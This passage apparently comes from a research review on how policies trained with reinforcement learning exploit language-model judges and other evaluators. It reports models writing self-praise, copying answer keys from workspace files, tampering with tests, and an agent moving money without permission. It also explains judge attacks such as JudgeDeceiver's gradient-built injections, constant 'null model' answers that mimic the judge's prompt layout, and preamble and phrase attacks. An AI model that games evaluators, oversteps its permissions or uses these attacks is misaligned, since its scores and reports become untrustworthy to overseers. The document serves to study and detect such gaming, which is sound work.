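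Two of the judges show that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was the same model fine-tuned to verify answers. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93% to 98%, but it also raised the acceptance rate for a lone symbol from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. This agrees with an earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues. Training doesn't always make a judge easier to exploit. Another trained verifier, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

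Exposure also predicted when an exploit would appear. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the exploit appeared, as one would expect if an exploit needs a fairly constant number of undeserved rewards to take hold. That number ranged from 234 to 804. In the worked example, the fitted curve predicts that the punctuation marks would appear at about step 58 and the bare claims of correctness, had they been the only exploit, at about step 119.

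Because the patterns made up a large share of the fine-tuning data in these runs, about a quarter, Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted that one pattern would be exploited first and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. The exploits came somewhat early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps, but within the error range the researchers had recorded.

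### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

The researchers also split the problems into hard ones, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Every exploit occurred on hard problems. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the run on hard problems had an exploit and the run on easy problems did not.

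GRPO's group comparison offers an explanation. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt. An accepted answer beats the group's mean by 1 − q, and the standard deviation, with the usual correction for small samples, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the accepted answer's advantage:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47 (2.65 without the small-sample correction). If it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. A worthless answer to a hard problem is often the only one in its group to pass, and it then has more than four times the advantage of one that passes alongside five correct answers. The average difference in the experiment was smaller. Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and about two thirds of answers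 to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

The rejected answers matter too. A pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other answers in the group. If its false-positive rate is f, its expected advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the punctuation marks in the worked example, where f = 0.6, this quantity is +1.0 on hard problems (q = 0.2) and −0.1 on easy problems (q = 0.65), where training makes the pattern rarer. For the bare claims of correctness, where f = 0.9, it is about +1.75 on hard problems and +0.52 on easy ones, so which pattern survives on easy problems depends on how strict the judge is. Multiplying this quantity by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure, although Lyu and colleagues treated this as a secondary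 analysis.

The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Even if it does, leaving out hard problems as a defence would remove the ones the policy can learn the most from.

### Takeovers and patches

The first exploit doesn't always last. When one worthless pattern makes up most of a group, the share of answers that the judge accepts approaches the false-positive rate for that pattern. Any pattern with a higher false-positive rate can then become more common, if the policy still writes it. In the worked example, once most answers were punctuation marks, the judge would accept about 60% of the group, and the bare claims, which it accepts 90% of the time, would start to replace the punctuation marks.

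Six of the runs had a second exploit, and in each the judge accepted the second pattern more readily than the first. The first exploit had the lower false-positive rate in four of the two-pattern runs. In three of those four, the other pattern took over 10, 20 and 130 steps later. In the fourth, the policy had stopped writing the other pattern by then, and the first exploit stayed. Exposure at the start is therefore a poor predictor of which exploit a long run ends with.

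To imitate a developer patching a judge's error, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In all four, the policy found an exploit other than the blocked pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, which delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other. In the other two, it blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the pattern that had dominated the original run did so again.

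Exposure predicted the new winning pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the other run, exposure predicted a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall. That pattern therefore offered little advantage, so the miss fits the expected-advantage formula.

### Errors shared across prompts

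GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but every prompt updates the same weights. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer on one prompt and rejects it on others, training on the first prompt raises that answer's probability while training on the others lowers it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect in a model so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong one, so its false-positive rate never changed. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

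Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the verifier accepted. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16% when all 64 problems shared the same one. In a control with separate parameters for each problem, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

The 16% depends heavily on one extreme run out of ten, and the median run ended at 11%, slightly below the starting level. The trend was more reliable, with more sharing leading to more exploitation at every learning rate at which training converged. Tripling the learning rate raised the wrong answers' share by about 57 percentage points when all problems shared one.

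Li and colleagues compared pairs of patches that removed equal numbers of a judge's errors and found differences of up to 38 percentage points in the trained model's accuracy. This suggests first fixing the errors that can be exploited on any problem, such as accepting stock phrases or stray symbols, because they are more dangerous than an isolated mistake about one problem. All the patterns in Lyu's experiment work on any problem.

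The effect of training also depends on what share of the accepted answers are exploits at the start. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, correctness fell from the outset when that share was half. When it was a tenth, acceptance and correctness both rose for as long as the researchers recorded them.

### Biases in open-ended judging

Judges of open-ended writing give graded scores, and their biases usually affect how they score real answers rather than empty ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to study such biases one at a time. A 27-billion-parameter judge scores each answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A second copy of the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects one chosen feature. The 4-billion-parameter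 policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the score without the bonus as their measure of quality.

The researchers tried four features: particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They tried each in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They counted hacking as having begun at the training step when the bonus had clearly inflated scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

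Policies exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones early in training. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Within each task, policies found features with higher ratios sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, whereas the pressure toward quality works against a feature common in poor answers. This is close to Egashira's conditional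 advantage.

Six runs are few, and the supporting evidence is weaker than the paper claims. The paper reports that the relationship held when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0 instead of 0.5. But at both sizes, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on health questions and a much later onset. The two biases came from different tasks, so something else about the tasks or features must also affect timing. One candidate is propensity. The researchers suspect that policies never found the other two biases, friendly closings in instruction following and rigid formats in health answers, because those features are rare in those tasks.

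How soon a policy finds a bias is also separate from how fast the favoured feature then spreads through its outputs. Most features spread quickly after onset. The favoured words in health answers went from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the bonus. The rigid format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. This was probably because the policy had trouble producing the format. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the policy produced the words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format only 66% of the time.

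The biases that the policy took longest to exploit did the most harm. On HealthBench, which also supplied the health questions for training, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 43.2 after training with the friendly-closing bonus, but only 36.1 with the self-praise bonus, which it took almost 400 steps longer to exploit. Self-praise also caused the largest drop in instruction following.

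CHERRL's measure of quality is itself a prompted judge. Two of the researchers scored samples from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The agreement is reasonable, but any bias the judge already had counts as quality in these results. An artificial bonus of half the scale is also probably larger and more consistent than most natural biases.

### Exploits that nobody planted

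Experiments that use seeding or added biases don't show what happens when a policy has to find an error unaided. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles. A program, not a language model, checked the answers, and the policy could tamper with the check. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their answers, while a Llama model of similar size almost never did.

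The fine-tuning data also affected how the models cheated. One model that had seen the examples nearly always disabled the test, while a model that had learned to cheat without them changed the puzzle to match an answer it could compute. Propensity therefore seems to matter outside Lyu's set-up too, and ordinary training data can raise it by accident.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit a language-model judge without the experiment being designed to produce this. During a set of 16 training runs for another project, one policy's score on factual questions suddenly climbed at around step 400. The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented context. The judge, GPT-4o, was given the reference answers, but in a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, it marked 31% of the policy's answers correct when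 only 7% contained the reference answer.

The judge's bias applied to every policy. When Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from three other models without changing their content, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Only one policy learned to exploit the bias, but the total of 16 runs probably makes this look rarer than it is. Four of them trained only on mathematics, which this judge didn't score, and only four trained entirely on its verdicts. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and hasn't seen the problem again. Su didn't measure how often each policy used such formatting at the start, so this case can't test whether that exposure would have predicted the exploit.

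### Auditing a judge and a policy before training

Lyu and colleagues propose measuring exposure to exploits before any training run. A developer lists known patterns, submits examples of each to the judge on several hundred problems, and samples the starting policy to see how often it writes them. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the number in one training run. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with seeded policies, 13 had a pattern that would earn at least 1.92 rewards per step. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. The threshold came partly from these same runs, and it will differ for other training lengths and settings.

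Sampling can't rule out rare patterns. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still earn up to 0.19 rewards per step, which was negligible over 300 steps. Extrapolating the timing curve far beyond its data would put such an exploit at around step 1,600, so a long run could reach it.

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI tried to estimate much lower rates of exploits in coding problems. Its researchers started a model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion when the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. It missed most early exploits because they involved no reasoning about cheating. The estimate's growth over the first few checkpoints still correctly distinguished the kinds of exploit that later became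 common from those that didn't. But the models learned the exploits by fine-tuning on examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and the test mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models that weren't.

A fixed judge's false-positive rate can also change during training. The judge treats a given string much the same way throughout, but a stronger policy writes more convincing wrong answers, which an audit of the starting policy would miss. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

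Monitoring during training can catch some of what an audit misses. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for new patterns in high-scoring answers. Without access to the hidden bonus, the agent detected hacking in all six exploited CHERRL runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six.

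All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Lyu's 12 successful predictions involve one small policy and three starting versions of it. The audit can only cover patterns that someone has thought to list, and a more capable policy may write a wider variety of answers, including some that fool a judge in ways not yet listed.

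## Exploits reported when models are optimized against an evaluator

Many of the exploits that an audit can test for come from reports of models exploiting their evaluators during optimization. In these reports, models praised or padded their answers, repeated words that the judge favoured, argued convincingly for false conclusions, or read the answer key. Similar exploits have worked against learned reward models, human raters and simple programs, so a report of a model gaming a language-model judge is weak evidence that such judges are unusually easy to game.

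### Self-praise and flattery

In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, and only answers judged to meet every criterion earned a reward. Early in the project, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into passing answers that fell short. The team then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation and that it not be cut off at the end. They report that this fully solved the problem, and that models trained without the two criteria tended to write self-praise or overlong answers.

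He and colleagues also fine-tuned a judge on expert gradings and found it harder to game than the original model, though they support this with examples instead of counts. The fine-tuned judge was much more accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73 against human gradings, compared with 0.52 before fine-tuning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.72 off the shelf, so the comparison may show only that a poor judge is easier to exploit than a good one, and not that off-the-shelf judges are easier to exploit in general.

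Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with a 30-billion-parameter model in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. When training covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with abnormally high scores and built a filter that gives a zero to any answer containing praise for the user's question or for the answer itself, whatever its other merits. They credit the filter with preventing sudden jumps in reward and allowing longer training, but they don't report how common such praise was.

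By October 2026, developers knew the exploit well enough to check for it routinely. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched its training data for answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. These answers had originally scored about 0.83. For evaluation, it switched to a judge prompt that requires a supporting quote from the answer for each content criterion, and it checked the quotes. This should stop a bare claim of success from earning credit, though a false statement on the right subject could still pass.

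Learned reward models also reward self-praise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against such a reward model. The share of answers containing self-praise rose by 11 percentage points in the version that answered directly and by 22 points in the version that reasoned first.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) blame conventional reward models for an exploit in which policies added long explanations of how perfectly a piece of writing met the user's request, even when it didn't. They proposed a judge as the remedy, although they trained theirs to compare pieces of writing. The CHERRL paper, by Wang, Hao and colleagues, nevertheless cites *Writing-Zero* among its examples of policies exploiting judges in rubric-based training.

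### Answers that almost meet the rubric

Some exploits are much harder to spot than self-praise, because the answers contain nothing odd. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and had three stronger models from different companies check the same answers. During training, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. On the separate HealthBench test, the model trained on medical questions peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

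Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from four runs, two of which used a more accurate judge. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer left unstated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training or between judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy wrote more and more answers of the kinds that the judge already wrongly credited, and does not seem to have discovered any particular trick.

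A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In Mahmoud's experiments, models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts, while models judging without it preferred the original policy on 78%. Shan and Shao, who discuss this case in their survey, note that 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain. The policy learned to include more of them. Its ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Other criteria rewarded safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor, and a stock disclaimer satisfied them. A better judge would not have fixed these problems. All the ratings came from language models, however, so we don't know which policy people would have preferred.

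### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimization in a business setting, mostly on legal documents. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another, the agent. A judge scores the agent's work, and a program keeps a rewrite only if the score doesn't fall.

For some tasks, the agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke a policy, quote the offending words and explain the decision. The judge compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects. The record of earlier rewrites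 contained no sign that the judge gave these terms extra weight. The optimizer found the exploit because matching vocabulary raised the score more easily than finding more defects.

Wahi also used a similar loop to rewrite the prompt of a code-quality judge so that its ratings would agree with reference ratings. With the tuned prompt, the judge agreed exactly on 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%), but on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). Agreement on the 39 directories outside the tuning set was therefore about 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because senior engineers rated the 15 tuning directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39.

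Four rounds of rewording the judge's rubric, with stricter definitions, score caps and extra checks, left agreement at or below its starting level of 46.3%. Agreement improved only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, rising from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 directories to 28. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of five directories is weak evidence at best.

Learned reward models can also give higher scores to particular words. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn heart reactions, as predicted by a reward model. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes tried to end conversations that the user wanted to continue. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to send hearts when a conversation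 is ending. The reward model had learned this pattern accurately, but hearts were a poor measure of conversation quality.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They gave people between three and ten minutes to check each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were wrong and hard to read.

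A language-model judge can reward false confidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests judges on questions that the available evidence can't settle, where the honest response is to say so. In one example, a language model wrote the rubric, and an answer that falsely gave a probability as exactly 0.0% scored 64 points more than the honest answer. The test's designers searched for such answers, so the example shows that the rubric rewards false confidence, but not that a policy would learn it in training.

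Judges can also be wrong about work that nobody wrote to deceive them. Wahi's judge scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, praising its conventional style, even though the program steadily leaked memory and would eventually crash. A human expert scored it 1. In another case, the judge described code as defensive when it silently discarded every error. The judge had identified the relevant lines but misjudged their effect, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped. A policy trained against this judge could earn high scores by making faulty code look tidy.

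### Reading and altering the grading materials

The most direct exploit is to copy the expected answer, which bypasses the judge's assessment. In Wahi's early tests, agents could read files in a workspace that still held the results of previous evaluations. They found the expected answer for the current case and copied it word for word. On a set of 47 contract cases, these agents scored 100%, while agents given the same instructions in a clean environment without file access scored 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, the agents that copied answers always scored 100%, and clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

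A mistake in the test set exposed the cheating. One of the 47 cases required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do if it analyzed the text honestly, and the cheating agents passed it. Wahi now deliberately plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. This catches any agent that copies every answer, however it got them, but not one that copies only some.

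The optimizer also benefited from errors elsewhere in the scoring system. While improving the code-quality judge, it once replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken prompt. In another case, a data-processing bug had marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimizer deleted the agent's correct tax rules. In both cases the false signal came from ordinary software, so the optimizer did not have to mislead a judge.

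### How gaming arises without training

A model that sees feedback on its earlier attempts can adapt to it even without a program that selects the best prompt, which Wahi's loop had. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In the first, a model repeatedly revises an output. A model asked to make Twitter posts more engaging made each new version more engaging but also more toxic. In the second, the model changes its course of action. An agent that was supposed to pay a bill received an error because the account held too little money, so it moved money from another account without permission.

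The evaluator can be the same model as the writer. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise essays using scores and comments from a second copy of itself. Over several rounds, the scores rose while human ratings stagnated or fell. The gap between the two depended on the model's size and on whether the writer and the evaluator could see the same conversation history.

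The model's weights stay the same in these loops, but each round adds information to its context about what the judge rewards. A written comment may convey far more than a single number, so a few rounds of detailed criticism could teach the model as much about the judge's preferences as many training steps would. This adaptation disappears when the conversation ends.

Wahi's safeguards have this weakness too. A language model, called the Teacher, reviews each proposed rewrite, and the optimizer can revise a rejected one up to three times with the earlier objections in its context. A rewrite that passes on the third attempt may suit the Teacher better without being any better otherwise. Fixed rules can veto the Teacher's approval, and the system reverses any rewrite that lowers the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds of optimization, these mechanical checks stopped or reversed 13 changes.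 The Teacher had approved six of them, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### What is specific to language-model judges

Optimizers exploited flawed measures long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of examples. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved into tall towers that fell over. An automatic bug-fixing system was supposed to produce programs whose output matched a file of correct answers, but one program deleted the file and passed by producing no output. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) mentions game-playing agents that drove in circles to collect checkpoints or paused indefinitely to avoid losing.

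Models can also exploit human evaluators. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot arm was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. According to OpenAI's account of the work, the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

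Most of the reported exploits have a close counterpart with another evaluator:

| Exploit | Language-model judge | Other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | He and colleagues | Learned reward model (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*) |
| Favoured words | Wahi | Learned reward model (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) |
| Including too much | Mahmoud and colleagues | Learned reward model (Jia and colleagues) |
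| Persuasive wrong answers | *ImpossibleRubrics*, in a deliberate test | Human raters (Wen and colleagues) |
| Tampering with the scoring | Wahi | Program (Lehman and colleagues) |

A unit test runs the code, so a comment claiming that the code works doesn't affect the result, but a language-model judge reads that comment along with the rest of the answer and may treat it as evidence. Learned reward models and people read such claims too, so this vulnerability isn't specific to off-the-shelf judges.

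The errors of off-the-shelf judges may be easier to anticipate than those of reward models. Several teams using different judges independently encountered self-praise, so a new team can test for it before training. A learned reward model also has errors that depend on its own training data, and few developers would have thought to test for "bye", for example.

Judges are also easier to patch than learned reward models. He and colleagues needed to add only two criteria to theirs. To stop a learned reward model from favouring long answers, *ODIN* (2024) had to change how the model was trained. It gave the model two outputs, trained one to follow length and the other to ignore it, and discarded the first before using the model as a reward. But an easy patch may not last, as Lyu's experiments with blocked patterns showed.

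### Noticing gaming without gold labels

A simple way to detect gaming is to score the same answers with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using prompts unlike those in training and a judge from a different model family. It tracks the difference between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge isn't ground truth.

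Akter and colleagues avoid relying on a second judge's opinion. Their evaluator stress test changes an answer in ways that shouldn't matter and checks whether its score changes. One set of changes alters the format, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs, while preserving the meaning. Another rewords or condenses the text while preserving the format. If F is the average drop in score from changing the format and C is the average drop from changing the wording, the test calculates

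G = F / (F + C)

A high G suggests that the score depends mostly on format. In one of the paper's examples, a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. A clear summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. For the summary, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.6 that worked best. For the repetitive answer, F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, which is negative because rewording the answer raised its score. That made G 1.63, which is above the threshold but also outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper says G must stay in.

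The researchers compared the test's results with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged cases that people also considered gaming, and recall is the share of gaming cases that the test flagged. On 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%. For language models, the paper reports 74.2% and 78.6% overall, but these are identical to its figures for GPT-4 judging summaries, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%. About 18% of the answers involved gaming, so in 1,000 answers the test would catch about 136 of the 180 gamed ones, miss 44 and wrongly flag about 53 others. The test is accurate enough to decide when people should look more closely, but not to filter training data automatically.

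The method still needs human labels. Akter and colleagues used them to choose the threshold, and one of the three detectors in their system tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The system typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Without the stress test, the system's F1 score was 0.69 instead of 0.73, so most of its accuracy came from other signals. The stress test also can't detect the kind of deception that Wen and colleagues found, because invented evidence remains after an answer is reworded or reformatted.

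Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels or second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap should shrink as a policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, changes in the gap closely followed the quality ratings from the three stronger models (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97). With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where those ratings peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising to the end. The gap can reveal that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete. With the more accurate judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though models that judged without the rubric preferred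 the original policy.

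## Deliberate attacks on language-model judges, and whether training would find them

Researchers who set out to fool language-model judges often succeed more than 90% of the time. To conclude that an optimizer would find the same errors and training would fail, we also need to show that a policy can get from ordinary answers to the attack, because an attacker can search through text that no policy would ever write.

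*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863 screened. Most only use a judge to grade results in some other area of security. Eight describe attacks on judges, and only one of those reports that a policy found the exploit by itself during training.

Two of the eight attacks require changing the judge's training data or its rubric. In one, poisoning 1% of the data used to fine-tune a judge tripled the score of the attacker's model. In the other, small edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while it still did well on the benchmark used to validate it. A policy in training can only change the text that the judge reads, and the attacks below also work through that text.

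### Attacks that use the judge's weights

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, attacked judges that pick the best of several answers to a question. The attacker controls one answer and hasn't seen the others. Their method, JudgeDeceiver, uses the judge's gradients to build text to insert in the attacker's answer. The gradients show how changes to the input would affect the judge's output. The inserted text is meant to make the judge choose that answer wherever it appears in the list, and to read reasonably naturally.

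According to Al Masoud and colleagues, JudgeDeceiver succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on average against four open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten attack. Text optimized on Llama-3-8B also succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% of the time against GPT-4, though the attackers didn't have either model's weights. Shi and colleagues tried to detect the attacks using perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) and other methods. The detectors missed at least 40% of attacks, and in some settings all of them.

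One of the case studies was RLAIF, where the judge's choices become training data. The attacker plants the text among the candidate answers. This attack shows that someone with access to the data could corrupt training, but not that a policy would learn to write such text itself.

### Attacks that use only the judge's scores

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, could send queries to GPT-4, the judge behind several automatic leaderboards, but didn't have its weights and didn't use the test questions. They entered "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. These beat or matched the best verified real models of the time:

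| Leaderboard | Constant answer | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The constant answer imitates the layout of the judge's prompt so that the judge treats a fake comparison as the real one. On AlpacaEval, a handwritten version won 76.8% of the time, and an automatic search for a better opening raised the win rate further. The handwritten version won only 2.9% and 0.4% of the time with two Llama 3 judges, possibly because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. The search raised both rates to about 95%.

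A human reader would spot these answers at once. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, produced an attack that people hardly notice. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write preambles, instructions that the answering model reads before each question. The judge, Command R+, saw only the final answer, and its grade from 1 to 10 was the reward. The table gives average ratings for answers by one model, Command R7B:

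| Evaluator | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (the judge used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |
| Human experts | 6.22 | 6.24 |

All four judges, including three that had played no part in the training, gave higher ratings to answers written with the preambles, but the human experts saw no difference. Across the answering models tested, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 45.9% without preambles and 44.2% with them. The answers with preambles set out their reasoning under clearer headings, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this layout alone earned the extra points. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of these answers as suspicious, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. Some of the preambles were repetitive or even meaningless,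 but the answers remained fluent.

The gains were smaller for stronger answering models, at 0.35 points for Command R and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Attacks that need only a similar model, or none

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, were the first to systematically attack prompted judges of text quality. They looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it was attached to. They searched on FlanT5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, using 40 summaries for one task and 24 chat replies for another. They then tried the phrases on larger judges.

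On FlanT5-XL itself, four words raised the average score of a summary from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. In the chat task, the phrases transferred well to nearly all the other judges, including GPT-3.5. They transferred less consistently for summaries, and the stronger judges were less affected when rating overall quality than when rating one specific attribute.

The phrases had far less effect on a judge that compares two texts. Adding four words to a text raised its average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. To raise an absolute score, a phrase only has to trigger undeserved high ratings. In a comparison, it has to help against whatever text appears beside it, and it has to do so from both positions because Raina and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders.

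The absolute judge may have been easier to fool partly because it was less accurate, but the format itself also seems to matter. For the overall quality of summaries, the absolute judge's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.25, compared with 0.55 for the pairwise judge. For the continuity of chat replies, both correlations were about 0.43, yet the attack still raised the absolute score from 3.02 to 4.32 while adding only four points to the chance of winning a comparison. Comparing answers isn't a general defence, since JudgeDeceiver and the constant answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto all beat judges that do this.

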